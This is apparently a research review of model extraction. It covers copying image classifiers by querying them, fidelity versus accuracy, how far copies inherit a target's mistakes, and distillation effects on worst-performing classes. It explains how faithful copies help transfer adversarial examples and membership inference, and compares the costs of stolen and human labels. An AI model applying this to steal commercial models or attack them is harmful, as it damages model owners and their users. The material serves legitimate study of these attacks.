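Some copiers have good reason to want a copy that makes the same mistakes as its target. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that performs the task well without paying to develop it, and has no use for the target's mistakes. In reconnaissance, the copier uses the copy to prepare another attack on the target, so the copy has to reproduce the target's behavior, including its mistakes. Correia da Silva, lead author on the Copycat papers, drew a similar distinction in a 2023 doctoral thesis. One copier is a company that wants a competitor's accuracy, and the other is someone who wants to trick a malware or spam detector.

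One such attack uses adversarial examples. The copier can inspect the copy's parameters but not the target's, so they use the copy to calculate which small changes to a picture would alter its answer, then send the altered picture to the target. The attack succeeds if the target's answer changes too, which is more likely if the two models place the boundaries between classes in the same positions. A copy that has corrected the target's mistakes has different boundaries there, so changes that alter its answer are less likely to alter the target's.

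Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. It can use the model's confidence as evidence, so the copy needs to match the target's confidence as well as its top answers. A copier may also want to examine a model's internal representations for information about the input that is unrelated to the model's task. Jagielski and colleagues associate this use with an even stricter goal, a copy that gives the same output as the target for every possible input.

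The same logic applies to someone who studies a copy to find out where the target fails. If the target misclassifies rabbits seen from behind, training the copy on correct labels for those pictures would make it more accurate, but testing it wouldn't reveal the target's mistake.

For these purposes, the target's answers are the right labels by definition, but Jagielski and colleagues doubted that training on them produces a faithful enough copy. In their clothing experiment, fidelity on ordinary test images averaged 93.4% over ten extractions, even though the copier had the target's exact training data and settings. Using the target's random starting parameters and order of training pictures as well raised fidelity only to 93.7%, because small variations in the graphics processor's calculations remained.

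That figure means the copy could still differ from the target on most of the target's mistakes. Models in this experiment were about 90% accurate. If the target is wrong on 10% of the test images and the copy disagrees with it on 6.6%, all of the disagreements could fall on the target's mistakes, in which case the copy would repeat only about a third of them.

Fidelity was much lower on adversarial examples, the inputs that matter for the first kind of attack. It was 67.1% when the copy was trained with different random choices from the target's, and 73.6% when it was trained with the same ones. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that training on a target's answers is poorly suited to high-fidelity extraction. They developed a method to calculate the target's parameters directly from its outputs, but in 2019 it worked only for networks with one hidden layer. It also required very precise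 raw scores, which a service that returns only hard labels doesn't provide.

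## The view that the target is a cheap and fallible annotator

A copier who wants a model that does the task well, whether or not it resembles the target, can treat the target as a fast, cheap and fallible annotator. Stolen labels are then as useful as any other labels of the same quality, and the target's mistakes are annotation errors that the copier would be better off without.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that much of model extraction amounts to using the target as a labelling oracle, meaning anything that returns a label on request. Papers on extraction commonly claim or assume that a copier avoids the cost of both collecting and labelling data. Shafran and colleagues found that the copier often saves only the cost of labelling, because current attacks rely on pictures from the target's own data distribution. Someone who already has such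 pictures has already met the cost of collecting them, and could buy the labels elsewhere.

### How much the pictures matter

Shafran and colleagues varied the share of the copier's pictures that came from the target's own distribution, from none to all. Access to these pictures affected the copy more than the other factors they studied, including the strategy for choosing queries.

Shafran and colleagues also compared soft, hard and original labels. Soft labels gave a gain of about 4% when the copier had little in-distribution data, but the gain disappeared as the amount of data grew. Soft labels are more detailed, so they should also reveal more about the target. They concluded that, for a copier with enough in-distribution data, the target's labels reveal little more about its decision boundaries.

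Another possible explanation for the disappearing gain is that, with enough pictures on both sides of a boundary, hard labels can locate it too, so soft labels add nothing. The copier would then be learning the target's boundaries from either kind of label. The comparison with original labels is therefore more important, since those labels contain no information about the target.

Other experiments support the claim about pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues copied three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using hard labels throughout. Copies of one design, trained on 45,000 pictures from different sources, had these accuracies:

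- about 95% with pictures from CIFAR-10 itself
- 88% to 91% with CINIC-10, a different collection with the same ten classes
- 74% to 79% with pictures from an image generator

Training the copy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures gave 82% to 83%, a higher score than training it on 45,000 generated pictures. The test pictures also came from CIFAR-10, which favours training on that dataset, but a copier who wants to match the target on the target's own task would be tested on the same kind of pictures.

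A copier with no photographs could still train a usable copy on the generated pictures, using fewer queries than the target had training pictures. By contrast, data-free attacks in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues averaged more than 100 queries per training picture. A copier without in-distribution data is at a disadvantage, but doesn't always need a huge number of queries to make up for it.

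The pictures can be valuable even without labels. Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, unlabelled, and limited the number it could send to the target. They used MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for the remaining pictures and also trains on those guesses. With 250 queries, the copy reached 88.0% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 53.4% with 250 stolen labels and 86.5% with 4,000. One person could label 250 pictures in an afternoon, so a copier that already has the pictures hardly needs the target.

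Their ImageNet experiment is less favourable to the labelling view. Stolen labels improved accuracy less with all the pictures than with a tenth of them, partly because there were fewer errors left to correct. As a share of those errors, the gain rose from 5% to 7% for the smaller network and from 8% to 9% for the larger one. However, this target had been trained on a billion pictures, which made it an unusually well-trained annotator.

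A theoretical result also casts doubt on whether a target's answers reveal its boundaries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks whose output is non-zero only in a tiny part of the input space. If each input feature can take *p* values, a network with one hidden layer of 3*k* units can require on the order of *p*^*k* queries to copy exactly. With 256 brightness levels and *k* = 3, that is about 17 million queries for a layer of nine units. These networks are worst cases, and an ordinary classifier may have no such hidden regions.

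### What the same labels would cost from people

A copier who treats the target as an annotator should compare it with other annotators. Suppose, in an invented example, that a copier has 20,000 in-domain pictures. The target costs $1 per 1,000 answers and gets 10% of them wrong, and 60% of its mistakes fall among the 4,000 pictures on which it is least confident. Human annotators cost $20 per 1,000 answers and get 5% wrong, at random and independently of one another.

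| | Cost | Pictures labelled | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels everything | $20 | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) |
| People label what $20 buys | $20 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| People label everything once | $400 | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) |
| Three people vote on every picture | $1,200 | 20,000 | 145 (0.7%) |
| Target labels everything, people redo the 4,000 least confident | $100 | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) |

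For $20, the copier can buy 20,000 labels from the target or 1,000 better ones from people. The larger set is probably the better purchase. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, increasing the number of CIFAR-10 pictures from 1,000 to 20,000 raised the accuracy of the same kind of copy from about 82% to about 94%, although the targets had mislabelled some of the pictures.

With more money, the copier can remove some of the mistakes. Having three people vote on each label reduces human error if their mistakes are independent, because the vote can be wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same picture. Querying the target repeatedly does not correct its mistakes in this way. The last row shows the cheapest way to reach a 5% error rate. The target labels the easy pictures, and people correct 1,200 of its mistakes but introduce 200 of their own. The copier needs the target's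 confidence scores for this, so it doesn't work if the service returns only hard labels.

Human labels and the target's labels would not be interchangeable even if they cost the same and had the same error rate. If people also got 10% wrong, but at random, both sets would contain 2,000 errors, and the copy would be less likely to learn the human ones. Someone who wants accuracy should then prefer the human labels. Real annotators also make systematic errors, such as confusing two similar species, so the advantage of human labels would be smaller than this example suggests.

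The copier also has to collect the pictures. If each one costs 10 cents, that adds $2,000, bringing the total to $2,020 with the target's labels and $2,400 with one human label per picture. Using the target's labels then saves only 16%. The economic argument by Shafran and colleagues is mainly that the copier still has to pay for the pictures, which are the larger expense.

The conclusion depends heavily on the price of a human label. If the pictures were medical scans and a specialist charged $5 for each, human labels would cost $100,000, and using the target would save the copier 98% of the total. Queries can also be cheaper than in the example. In 2018, Correia-Silva and colleagues paid Microsoft about 10 cents per 1,000 queries. The cost of building a comparable model from scratch is harder to establish, and the review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists it as an open question.

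### The reply from the fidelity side

This comparison is irrelevant to someone who wants the copy for reconnaissance. That copier also needs the target's incorrect predictions, as *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) points out, and human annotators cannot supply them.

The reply is sound, but it concerns an aim that much of the research doesn't measure. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* itself focuses on theft and scores its copies on the target's test set, as earlier work did. For papers like this, the labelling view raises the right question, which is whether the copier could have got the same accuracy more cheaply.

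A defender of fidelity can also argue that stolen labels teach a copy something about the target beyond its correct answers. In the ImageNet experiment, stolen labels raised fidelity more than they raised accuracy in all four comparisons, most clearly for the larger network trained on all the pictures. The differences are small, though, and in one comparison the two gains were almost equal.

Higher fidelity doesn't guarantee that a copy can substitute for the target either. Baltz and colleagues found that copies with similar fidelity could differ considerably in group fairness (how evenly a model treats different groups). A copier who needs to match the target's group fairness cannot rely on the average rate of agreement.

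### Copying with unrelated pictures

The labelling view least well explains copies trained on pictures that have no correct label. Labelling a sofa as a sparrow is useless as annotation, yet training on such labels can produce a working bird classifier.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) copied four classifiers using random photographs from ImageNet. They sent 60,000 pictures and received the full probabilities. For comparison, they also trained copies on the target's own training pictures, again with the target's probabilities as labels. "Shared classes" in the table is the percentage of the target's classes that are also ImageNet categories.

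| Task | Shared classes | Target's training pictures | Target's accuracy | Copy, target's pictures | Copy, ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 23,300 | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 6,000 | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 14,300 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 34,100 | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

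Orekondy and colleagues found that when the targets assigned pictures to classes missing from the query set, the labels made no sense to a person. The copies still recognised those classes in the test pictures. The researchers also copied a commercial image-analysis service and reported a reasonable result for as little as $30. If unrelated pictures are free to download, a copier like this avoids the cost of both data and labels.

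Shafran and colleagues argue that these attacks implicitly depend on access to the target's distribution. A huge public collection contains many pictures close to the target's task, even if nobody chose them for that reason. The object classifier fits this explanation well, since it shares the most classes with ImageNet and its copy came closest to the target.

The bird classifier fits this view better than the 1% overlap suggests. That figure counts only matching categories, and ImageNet has many birds of other species. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a strategy that learned which pictures were most useful to send. For this target it chose mainly birds and other animals, which raised the copy's accuracy from 68.0% to 69.7%. The useful queries were therefore closer to the task than the phrase "random photographs" suggests.

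About 6,000 in-distribution pictures, taken from the bird classifier's own training set, also produced a better copy than 60,000 pictures from ImageNet. All the copies started from a network already trained on ImageNet with its original labels, so they could recognise feathers, furniture and much else before they learned anything from the target.

The eye disease result is harder to explain this way. ImageNet shares no classes with that task, and photographs of the retina look little like ordinary ones. The test set had equal numbers of images from each stage, so guessing would score 20%. The copy closed 73% of the gap between that score and the target's. It was the weakest of the four copies, but pre-training on everyday objects could not have taught it which retina belongs to which stage, so the labels it was trained on must have contained information about how the target separates the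 stages.

Shafran and colleagues examined this kind of leak by altering the target's answers on out-of-distribution inputs so that they revealed less. The altered target lost some accuracy on its own task, so an owner who withheld this information would give honest customers a worse service. A copier with in-distribution pictures could still use the target as an annotator. The lost accuracy also makes the experiment harder to interpret as a test of the leak, because a less accurate target would tend to produce a less accurate copy even if its answers on unrelated pictures had not changed.

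Soft labels seem to matter more for unrelated pictures than the 4% gain suggests. When Orekondy and colleagues returned only the top class for each ImageNet picture, the copy of the object classifier kept 76% to 84% of its performance. If a photograph belongs to none of the target's classes, the top class means little, and most of the useful information is in how the target spreads its probability over the other classes, which an annotator's label doesn't show.

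### Where the two views predict different results

Both views predict that training on in-domain pictures with stolen labels will produce an accurate copy, so we can't use its accuracy to tell which view is right. Three other experiments could distinguish between them.

One test is to correct the target's wrong labels on a fixed set of in-domain images and retrain the copy. If the wrong labels are annotation noise, the copy should become more accurate. If they help the copy learn, as Correia-Silva and colleagues suggested in 2018, its accuracy should stay the same or fall.

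The second is to train one network on stolen labels and another on human labels for the same pictures, with the same number of errors in each set. If stolen labels reveal little about the target's boundaries, the two networks should repeat the target's mistakes about equally often. If the labels transmit the target's rule, the network trained on them should repeat many more of those mistakes.

The third test is to replace every picture in an unrelated query set that resembles the target's task with one that doesn't. If unrelated pictures work because of hidden overlap with that task, the copy should lose most of its accuracy. If the target's answers reveal its decision boundaries wherever the queries fall, the copy should lose much less, and more queries should recover some of the loss.

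## Whether the copy learns the target's mistakes

In the most detailed experiments on this question, copies trained on 45,000 real photographs repeated between a fifth and a half of their targets' mistakes. Some of those repeats would probably have happened without copying, because separately trained models tend to fail on the same photographs.

Oliynyk and colleagues ran these experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2025, with three targets. SimpleNet, which has about 5 million parameters, scored 91.8% on the test set. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each. One started from random parameters ("from scratch") and scored 93.6%, and the other started from parameters already trained on ImageNet and scored 97.1%.

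Each target had 180 copies, which varied in their network, the source and number of query pictures, and the method of choosing those pictures. All the copies learned from hard labels. The SimpleNet copies were trained from scratch, while the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 copies started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

### What happened to each mistake

The strongest copier in the study used the target's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Its copies matched the target's answer on 95% to 98% of the test pictures that the target got right, but on only 44%, 21% and 51% of those that the target got wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that a target's mistakes are much harder to learn than its correct answers.

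When a copy doesn't repeat one of the target's mistakes, it may give the right answer or a different wrong one. The published scores separate these cases, because subtracting joint accuracy from the copy's accuracy gives the mistakes that the copy corrected. On the mistakes it neither repeated nor corrected, the copy gave a different wrong answer. The counts below are for 10,000 test pictures.

| Target | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from scratch | Pre-trained ResNet-34 |
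|---|---|---|---|
| Target's mistakes | 824 | 639 | 286 |
| Copy repeats the mistake | 359 (44%) | 135 (21%) | 147 (51%) |
| Copy corrects it | 325 (39%) | 452 (71%) | 112 (39%) |
| Copy gives a different wrong answer | 140 (17%) | 52 (8%) | 27 (9%) |
| Copy wrong where the target was right | 474 | 146 | 177 |
| **Target's accuracy** | 91.8% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| **Copy's accuracy** | 90.3% | 96.7% | 96.5% |

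The copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 corrected 452 of its target's mistakes and introduced 146, so it beat its target by three percentage points. The copy started from ImageNet training and its target did not, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the stolen labels. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, pre-trained copies beat from-scratch targets in all four pairings. A ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet gained the most, scoring 96.3% against its target's 91.8%. No copy built on SimpleNet beat its target, and neither did any copy of the pre-trained target.

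When a copy also failed on a picture that its target got wrong, it chose the same wrong class 72% of the time for both from-scratch targets and 84% of the time for the pre-trained one. A random choice among the nine wrong classes would match 11% of the time. The gap between the 44% and 21% repeat rates therefore comes from how many mistakes the copies corrected. The high match rates are weak evidence of copying, because a picture may have only one plausible wrong answer, such as "dog" for a blurred cat.

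### Whether the queries contained mistakes to learn

A copy trained on hard labels can learn a target's mistake only if the labels reflect it. The CIFAR-10 queries in these experiments were pictures from the dataset's training set, which the targets had also trained on. Networks often label their own training pictures almost perfectly. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks that were right on 99.98% of their training pictures but only about 61% of new ones.

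If the CIFAR-10 targets behaved similarly, their stolen labels were nearly identical to the original labels. Oliynyk and colleagues don't report the targets' training accuracy, but the copies' scores are indirect evidence. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the ResNet-18 copies all scored about 95%, although the targets' accuracies ranged from 91.8% to 97.1%. The SimpleNet copies scored within 0.4 points of one another, as did the ResNet-34 copies. If the weakest target had mislabelled many more of the queries than the strongest, its copies should have done worse.

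The result was different with CINIC-10, the separate collection with the same ten classes. ResNet-18 copies trained on 45,000 of its pictures scored 87.6%, 89.4% and 91.4%, in the same order as their targets. The stolen labels certainly contained mistakes. On 5,000 held-out CINIC-10 pictures, the copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 matched the target's answer 77.9% of the time and the original label 71.0%. These figures can differ only because of pictures the target mislabelled, so it mislabelled at least 6.9% of the 5,000.

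The next table gives the share of the target's test mistakes that each copy repeated, first with CIFAR-10 queries and then with CINIC-10 queries. All the copies trained on 45,000 pictures.

| Copy | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 44% → 51% | 48% → 51% | 44% → 44% |
| ResNet-18 | 23% → 43% | 30% → 43% | 44% → 47% |
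| ResNet-34 | 19% → 40% | 21% → 42% | 51% → 42% |

The repeat rate rose in seven pairings, stayed level in one and fell in one. Oliynyk and colleagues suggested that copies repeat more mistakes when copy and target both start from scratch or both start pre-trained. That fits the ResNet-34 copies trained on CIFAR-10, which repeated far more of the pre-trained target's mistakes than of the other targets'. But with CINIC-10 queries, the same kind of copy repeated 40% to 42% of every target's mistakes, so the suggestion doesn't hold in general.

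The CINIC-10 copies were also less accurate, and lower accuracy alone makes a copy miss more of the pictures its target got wrong. To separate this effect from copying the target's mistakes, we can follow the ResNet-18 copies of the from-scratch ResNet-34 as the number of queries grows.

| Queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: copy's accuracy | 82% | 89% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
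| CIFAR-10: mistakes repeated | 41% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| CINIC-10: copy's accuracy | 71% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| CINIC-10: mistakes repeated | 37% | 38% | 38% | 42% | 43% |

The copy trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures repeated 36% of the target's mistakes, and the one trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures repeated 43%, although both were 89% accurate. Differences in accuracy therefore explain only part of why some copies repeat more of the mistakes than others.

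The trends are stronger evidence. Additional queries made the copies more accurate with either collection. The copies also repeated fewer mistakes as CIFAR-10 queries were added, as one would expect of any improving model, but they repeated more as CINIC-10 queries were added. Better accuracy can't explain that rise, so the copies probably learned some of the mistakes from the stolen labels. All four pairings of a pre-trained copy with a from-scratch target show the same two trends. Pre-trained copies of the pre-trained target, which made only 286 mistakes, show no clear trend. Each figure describes a single copy, so small changes may be due to chance.

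Mistakes may be easier to learn than these results suggest, because the copies that learned so few of them had trained on pictures that their targets probably labelled almost perfectly. In theory, a copy with unlimited data would eventually reproduce every mistake, but only if the queries covered the kinds of picture on which the target fails. Pictures that the target hasn't trained on are therefore better for copying its mistakes, while its training pictures, if available, would be better for making the copy accurate.

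### Why target accuracy is not a ceiling on fidelity

In the experiments with matching architectures, fidelity never exceeded the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues inferred that a target's accuracy limits how faithfully anyone can copy it. But this pattern in their results isn't a necessary limit, since a perfect copy of a target with 60% accuracy would have 100% fidelity.

Fidelity and the target's accuracy both include joint accuracy, the share of pictures that both models get right. Fidelity also includes the target's mistakes that the copy repeats, while the target's accuracy also includes the pictures that only the copy gets wrong. Fidelity is therefore higher whenever the repeated mistakes outnumber the pictures that only the copy gets wrong. The copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 repeated 135 of its target's mistakes and got 146 pictures wrong that its target got right, so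 its fidelity (93.50%) was just below its target's accuracy (93.61%).

One exception in the same study is a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, which repeated 160 of its target's mistakes and made 141 new ones. Its fidelity (91.95%) was therefore higher than its target's accuracy (91.76%). Jagielski and colleagues had already exceeded this supposed ceiling on fidelity in 2019 with a copy of a house-number digit classifier. The target was 97.4% accurate, and the copy, made with 4,000 queries and MixMatch, agreed with it on 97.6% of the test pictures.

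The weaker claim, that accurate targets are easier to copy faithfully, has more support. Any competent copy will agree with most of a target's correct answers, and a more accurate target gives more of them. Even so, SimpleNet copies trained on CIFAR-10 had 91.4% fidelity to the from-scratch ResNet-34 and only 90.3% to the more accurate pre-trained one. With 45,000 generated pictures instead of CIFAR-10, fidelity was 68.3% and 51.0%, respectively.

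### How often separately trained models make the same mistakes

Suppose a copy repeats 43% of its target's mistakes. To tell how many of those came from the stolen labels, we need to know how often a similar model trained on the original labels makes the same mistakes. If that baseline is 5%, most of the repeats are due to copying, but if it is 40%, hardly any are.

Oliynyk and colleagues give no such baseline, but their CIFAR-10 copies may come close to one. If the targets labelled the CIFAR-10 queries almost perfectly, these copies in effect trained on the original labels, and the mistakes they shared with their targets had other causes. For the ResNet-18 copies of the from-scratch ResNet-34, the baseline would then be 30%, or 36% for a copy as accurate as the one trained on CINIC-10. Stolen labels would account for only 7 to 13 of the 43 percentage points. This estimate is rough because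 the target's training accuracy is unreported and the two sets of queries contain different pictures.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured a baseline directly in a knowledge distillation study of more than 4,000 models. In their main experiments, the student and teacher had the same architecture and starting parameters. The student learned from a weighted mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the original labels. A control network started from the same parameters but trained only on the original labels, with the pictures in a different order from the teacher's.

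On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, one teacher classified 60.5% of the test pictures correctly, and its controls gave the same answer as the teacher on 84.7%. The controls must therefore have shared the teacher's wrong answer on at least 24.2% of the pictures, so they made at least 61% of its mistakes without learning anything from it. The shared starting parameters probably raised this figure, and models with less in common should have a lower baseline.

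The experiment also tests whether a teacher has to make mistakes on the training pictures to pass them on. The teachers that were right on 99.98% of those pictures raised their students' agreement with their wrong answers by only about 0.2 points over the best control, even when the teachers' probabilities had 90% of the weight. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained other teachers with RandAugment, which randomly distorts pictures during training. These teachers were right on about 84% of the training pictures, and their test accuracy rose to about 64%. They raised their students' agreement with their wrong answers by about 12 points. RandAugment changes more than the number of mistakes in the labels, but the result fits the explanation for the CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 copies.

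Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when students clearly became more like their teachers, agreement usually grew more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. For a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare, the largest increases were 10 points on wrong answers and just over 2 points on right ones. Oliynyk and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they compared total agreement, which is high on right answers because any competent model gets most of them right. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much the teacher raised agreement above a control's. A control that already matches 95% of the right answers can gain only 5 more points, which explains part of the difference between right and wrong answers.

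Baseline agreement on errors can be high among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for these factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

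Two papers from late 2026 report that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports positively correlated errors in at least 89% of 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

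These percentages show that the same wrong answer from two models is poor evidence that one learned from the other. They can't serve as a baseline for an image classifier, because language models often share training text, and two models are far more likely to agree by chance on one of three wrong options to a question than on one of nine wrong classes for a picture.

### The limit set by random variation

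Some of a target's mistakes are accidents of a single training run. If its owner retrained it on the same pictures, with different starting parameters or in a different order, it would avoid some of these mistakes and make others. These accidental mistakes are the best evidence of copying, because there is no particular reason for a model trained on the original labels to make them too.

The target's mistakes are also hard to reproduce. In the clothing experiment described earlier, fidelity stayed between 93% and 94% whether Jagielski and colleagues fixed the starting parameters, the order of the pictures, both or neither. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that an established extraction method reached 94.25% fidelity to a ResNet trained on CIFAR pictures, even with the target's architecture, starting parameters, training data and optimiser settings.

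Jagielski and colleagues also found that models agreed most easily on pictures typical of their class. Models should therefore disagree most often on unusual pictures, where a target is more likely to be wrong.

The 93% to 94% range applies to those experiments and isn't a general limit. The pre-trained ResNet-34 copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 target reached 96.8% fidelity with hard labels, though it still didn't reproduce about half of the target's mistakes.

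### When distillation makes errors worse

The copies described so far either repeated the target's mistakes or corrected them. A student can also do worse than its teacher on the classes where the teacher is least accurate, even if the student's overall accuracy improves.

In *Teacher's pet* (2021), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared students trained partly on a teacher's probabilities with identical networks trained only on the original labels. They scored each network on all classes and on its own ten worst classes. To study rare classes, they also removed pictures from CIFAR-100's training set until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. In the results below, the teacher and student had the same architecture.

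| | All classes, original labels | All classes, distilled | Ten worst, original labels | Ten worst, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 75.2% | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 43.2% | 45.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

Distillation raised accuracy on the worst classes of ordinary CIFAR-100 but lowered it on those of ImageNet and the uneven CIFAR-100. In a separate ImageNet experiment with six pairings of large and small networks, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell every time, by between 0.4 and 3.8 points. With 100 test pictures per class, the uneven CIFAR-100 drop from 2.3% to 0.9% is only about 15 pictures in 1,000, and the network already got almost all of them wrong without distillation.

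To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues divided the classes of the uneven CIFAR-100 into ten groups, ordered by the teacher's accuracy. For each test picture, they subtracted the teacher's highest probability for any wrong class from its probability for the right one. The average was negative in five groups, which means the teacher tended to be confidently wrong there. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. Because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, it also picks up this misplaced confidence.

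A class's rarity alone doesn't cause the harm. On a version of CIFAR-10 with equally uneven class sizes, distillation raised the accuracy of the worst class from 60.3% to 64.7%. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a network can still learn some classes from a few examples, and that distillation helps when it can.

Their remedy gives the teacher's answers less weight on classes where it does badly, and none where it is wrong on average. On the uneven CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%, above that of the network trained on original labels. A copier who has only stolen labels can't use this remedy, because it needs original labels both to measure the teacher's accuracy on each class and to replace its answers. The ordinary students in this study also trained partly on original labels, so a copy trained without them might do worse.

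Later work has tried to correct the problem. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) trained teachers and students to improve accuracy on their worst class as well as their average accuracy. Some of the students had better worst-class accuracy than their teachers. During training, the method gives more weight to classes on which the student performs poorly in a held-out set. Wang and colleagues note that using original labels for that set may protect the student from the teacher's errors, though these labels cost more than the teacher's answers.

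*SiNGER* (2025), a paper on distilling large image models, reports a related problem on iNaturalist 2019, a set of wildlife photographs with many rare classes. The teacher's predictions were least certain for the rare classes, and the student inherited that uncertainty. The student sometimes did worse than the same network trained without distillation.

### When a stronger student corrects its teacher

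The pre-trained copies that beat their targets resemble what AI safety researchers call "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a stronger model trains only on a weaker model's answers and does better than the weaker model. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model at the level of GPT-4, trained on the answers of one at the level of GPT-2, could outperform it and recover a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

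The comparison with extraction holds only if the weaker model's labels contain mistakes. A pre-trained ResNet-34 that trains on nearly perfect labels from SimpleNet has few mistakes to correct, and its higher score on new images may come entirely from its pre-training. With CINIC-10 queries, where the labels did contain mistakes, the ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet scored 88.7%, three points below its target. That isn't a fair test either, because the copy was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

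One theory of weak-to-strong generalization is that a strong student corrects some of its weak supervisor's mistakes because it cannot fit them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews work in which the student's gain grows with this misfit. For example, a supervisor might call every animal on grass a cow. If the student's features separate animals by shape and cannot easily express a rule about grass, the student will tend to fit the correct labels and miss the wrong ones. If it represents grass just as easily as shape, it can learn the mistake exactly.

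A student may also outperform its teacher because it has more capacity, has stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), or stops training before it learns the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* examines whether a student could still outperform its teacher with the same capacity, no such penalty and training that continues until it converges. The paper proposes a mechanism for that case, starting with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs.

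*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), also a study of linear regression, finds that a student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the directions of the data it learns well, but filters out much of the teacher's random error in the directions it barely learns. If classifiers behave similarly, this supports the earlier argument that copies learn broad mistakes and smooth over scattered ones. The paper also finds that filtering can't remove the harm done when the teacher fails to capture part of the task, because a student that could have learned that part may discard it to match the teacher.

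A target's accuracy only partly determines its value as a supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, for a class of simplified students, that which supervisor is best depends on which of its errors the student can learn. A less accurate target could therefore be better to learn from if its mistakes are more scattered.

Closer imitation doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses teachers that cannot represent part of the true task. Their students can keep getting closer to them even after the students' error on the true task stops falling.

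Weak-to-strong training still falls short of training on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites several studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which students beat their weak teachers but did worse than models trained on the original labels. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the new data differ from the data the teacher learned from. A copier who sends a target pictures unlike those it was trained on is in much the same position. The paper's own method uses a network's internal activations to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are correct, so that the student can train on only those.

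## Whether uneven class frequencies harm the copy, and whether balancing helps

The invented pet classifier labeled 1,000 unrelated pictures, calling 700 "dog", 250 "cat" and 50 "rabbit". The copier can train on these labels as they are, adjust them to match the class frequencies of the target's own training set, or make the three classes equally frequent. Leaving the labels alone keeps every answer the copier has collected. Matching the training set gives the copy the same mix of classes that the target learned from, but an outsider rarely knows it. Making the classes equal prevents the "rabbit" examples from having too little influence on the copy's training.

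With unlimited data and a flexible enough copy, the class mix of the training data wouldn't matter, but real copies make errors, and the mix affects which classes those errors fall in. Suppose the test set has 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 rabbits, and a small copy must misclassify either all the rabbits or a quarter of the cats. Misclassifying the rabbits lowers ordinary accuracy by 10 points, and misclassifying the cats lowers it by 15. Macro-averaged accuracy drops by 33 points for the rabbits and only 8 for the cats. Training on a 60/30/10 mix pushes the copy towards misclassifying the rabbits, while training on equal classes pushes it towards misclassifying the cats. Which mix is better therefore depends partly on the score, and the Copycat papers use the macro average, which favours equal classes.

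### When the target almost never gives a label

Microsoft's Emotion API answered "contempt" fewer than 60 times in 3.42 million photographs. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would take at least 57 million photographs and cost about $5,700 in 2018 prices. Correia-Silva and colleagues trained their copy without this class, so it could never answer "contempt". The omission did not lower the copy's measured accuracy, because their test set covered only the other seven expressions, but it would matter to someone who wanted to reproduce all of the service's behaviour.

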